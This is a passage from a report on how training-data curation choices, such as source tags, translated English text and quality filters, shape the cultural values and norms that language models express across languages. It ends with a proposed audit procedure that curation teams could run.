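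The test had 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency releases census figures. Each question came with a pair of countries, and a model succeeded if its preference shifted towards the right answer for both. The prompt named the country for all the models in the main comparison. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with tags succeeded on 24.1% of the pairs, and the one trained without them succeeded on 21.4%. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. The researchers used one random seed for training, so part of these small gaps could be chance.

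The larger model also gained 8.4 points on GlobalOpinionQA, a test based on opinion surveys in many countries, and 5.1 on NormAd, which tests judgements of whether behaviour fits a country's social norms. Its gain on WorldValuesBench, another test of values, was not statistically significant. Few other results connect a choice about pretraining data with tests of opinions and norms.

Tagging text with only its web address worked nearly as well as using all three tags. But when Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of training, models became worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without tags. Tags help a model distinguish between sources in its training data but can't make up for missing ones. They also help most when a prompt names a place, which users seldom do. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that careless use of tags could reinforce stereotypes about countries.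 They trained only on English text, so the effect on differences between languages is unknown.

Sahu and colleagues tested a related idea in post-training. They translated 50,000 English prompts from an instruction dataset into 66 other languages and had a language model tag each example by subject, task, place, language and type of cultural content. They then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter base model on these examples, with the tags added to the prompts and answers. They left all the tags off half the prompts so that the model would learn to work without them. They also trained a second copy on the same examples without any tags.

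| Test | Subject | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd | Social norms in different countries | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes about social groups | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| BLEnD | Everyday life in different countries | 30.0 | 29.0 |

Tagging the full dataset raised the NormAd score by a substantial 8 points without harming mathematics. Selecting only the cultural examples worked much less well. Further training a finished model on just those examples raised its NormAd score by 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5.0.

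However, the experiment added every kind of tag at once, so the tags for subject or task may have caused some of the improvement. The examples were also translated from English, so even a prompt tagged as concerning a wedding in Nepal came from an English dataset. NormAd measures how well a model judges which behaviour a country's norms allow, and a model could improve at this without favouring those norms when it gives advice. Tagging pretraining text in the same way remains a proposal.

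### Translated and synthetic text

When a language has little text, a developer can make more by translating English. *MultiSynt/MT*, the largest open example, consists of a random sample of 155 million high-quality English web pages translated into 36 languages. It has 182 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0, 153 times as much Irish and 79 times as much Norwegian Nynorsk. The larger translation models alone used about 3.1 million hours on A100 processors, though much smaller systems covered all 36 languages.

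In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, models trained on translated English pages needed about 28 billion tokens to match the benchmark scores that models trained on ordinary web text reached with 100 billion. With the full 100 billion, they scored about 15% higher. The English pages had passed a strict quality classifier, which may explain part of the gain, and each result comes from a single training run.

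The benchmarks may also favour translated text. The developers found that typical test questions tend to resemble the translated pages more than the native ones. Models trained on native text did better on tests of idioms and local knowledge in both written forms of Norwegian. A team that looked only at the standard benchmarks could conclude that it no longer needed text by Norwegian writers.

Translation would make languages more even in one sense, because the same pages would be used for all 36, but those pages come from English-language websites. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) notes that translated corpora inherit the content of their sources and lack the cultural knowledge of the target language's speakers. If a developer pooled the Maltese translations with the Maltese text in HPLT 3.0, native writing would make up about one word in 180. A model trained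 on that mix might give similar moral advice in Maltese and English mainly because it was trained on almost nothing by Maltese writers. This is an inference from the content, since none of these studies asked the models about moral or political questions.

A compromise is to train on translations first and native text afterwards. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) tried this with small models in Indonesian and Tamil. The combination often did better than native text alone, even with less native text. Tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as detecting toxic language, needed more native text. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that text near the end of training has more influence per document, which may be another advantage of this order. It also makes the choice of native text more important, because a final stage of mostly scripture or state media could have a larger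 effect than its share of the corpus implies.

Developers can also adapt synthetic text to a culture when they generate it. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), models trained on culturally adapted prompts answered 67.0% of culture-sensitive questions correctly in English, German and Spanish, compared with 60.5% for plain translations. But prompts designed to be more difficult led to a score of 66.6%, so the improvement may come from better prompts in general. *UPDESH* (2025), which describes synthetic training data for 13 Indian languages, advises developers to involve native speakers in choosing the starting material and judging the results. It also recommends informed consent and respect for local rules on who controls the data. For values, the choice of starting material probably matters more, since translating an American advice column into fluent Tamil doesn't remove the American values in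 its advice.

### An audit that a corpus team could run

A team can't tell from benchmark scores alone whether any of these practices made a model's values more even across languages. The procedure below would add that information to tests developers already run. Researchers have used most of its parts separately, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal.

| Part | What researchers have done | What remains untested |
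|---|---|---|
| Record the source mix around each step | Compared English text before and after quality filtering | The same comparison for every step in many languages |
| Train small models with and without the step | Measured capability in nine languages | Whether small models give stable answers about values |
| Test expressed values | Questioned finished models in many languages | Comparing models that differ by one curation step |

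The team would start by drawing a random sample of pages before and after each step, from language identification to rehydration, and labelling them by source. For each kind of source, it would calculate

selection ratio = share after the step ÷ share before it

A ratio of 1 means that the step left the source's share unchanged. In Wettig and colleagues' English data, the FineWeb-Edu filter had a ratio of about 0.5 for comment sections, 1.7 for religion and 4.2 for encyclopedia-style articles. If its ratio for comment sections were 0.1 in Bosnian, the filter would be reducing their share much more than it does in English. Equal ratios would show only that the step had changed the mix in the same way in both languages, not that the mix was good.

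Labelling the pages takes little compute. The largest of Idahl and colleagues' labelling models processes a million pages in about 10 hours on one H100 processor, so it could label a sample of 2,000 pages at each of six stages in 20 languages in about two and a half hours. The model covers 57 languages. Native speakers should check some of its labels, and they would have to do all the labelling in languages it doesn't cover.

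Publishing the removed pages would let outsiders repeat the calculation with their own categories. Penedo and colleagues did much of this by releasing the unfiltered version of FineWeb2. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk of publishing rejected pages, which include pornography, spam and personal information. Publishing only labels and document numbers would be safer. Idahl and colleagues have released over three billion records of this kind. Researchers could then count what a filter removed, but they would need the original crawl to read a page.

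The team would next train pairs of small models that differ only in whether their data went through the curation step. Penedo and colleagues did this with a separate model for each language, so that text in one language could not affect the results in another. If the step changes the models' answers, the team should repeat the comparison in a multilingual model, where training on English may hide the change.

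Choosing the questions is harder than training the models. Penedo and colleagues kept a benchmark only if scores rose steadily during training, varied little by chance and beat random guessing early on, and if the ranking of models stayed consistent. Only 84 of 197 candidates passed. A values test should also have little noise and a consistent ranking, but its scores needn't rise during training, because its questions have no correct answers. The team would have to check that a small model's answers stay the same when the questions are reworded or the options are reordered. If they don't, the team would need larger models or a simpler test, such as comparing the probabilities that the model gives to two opposing statements.

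Native speakers should write the test questions. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that translated tests can import outside assumptions about school curricula and common knowledge, and that surveys reduce culture to the topics they cover. It would also help to separate questions about core conduct, such as whether the model deceives people or helps with threats, from questions about contested subjects such as religious education. The team wants the same core conduct in every language. Answers on contested subjects may reasonably differ between languages, and the aim there is to find out whether a filter caused the difference.

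The team should respond differently to the two lists. If a filter makes the model more willing to deceive people in one language, the team should change the filter or correct the behaviour in post-training, then test again. If the filter moves the model's position on religious education, native speakers should read a sample of the removed pages before anyone decides that the shift is a fault. They may find that the filter removed mostly spam and abuse. If they find ordinary arguments between parents, the team could select the best pages within each kind of source, as in the two-language example, and measure how much capability the model loses. No experiment can determine how many benchmark points the team should give up to keep those arguments, so the team should publish its choice and its reasons.
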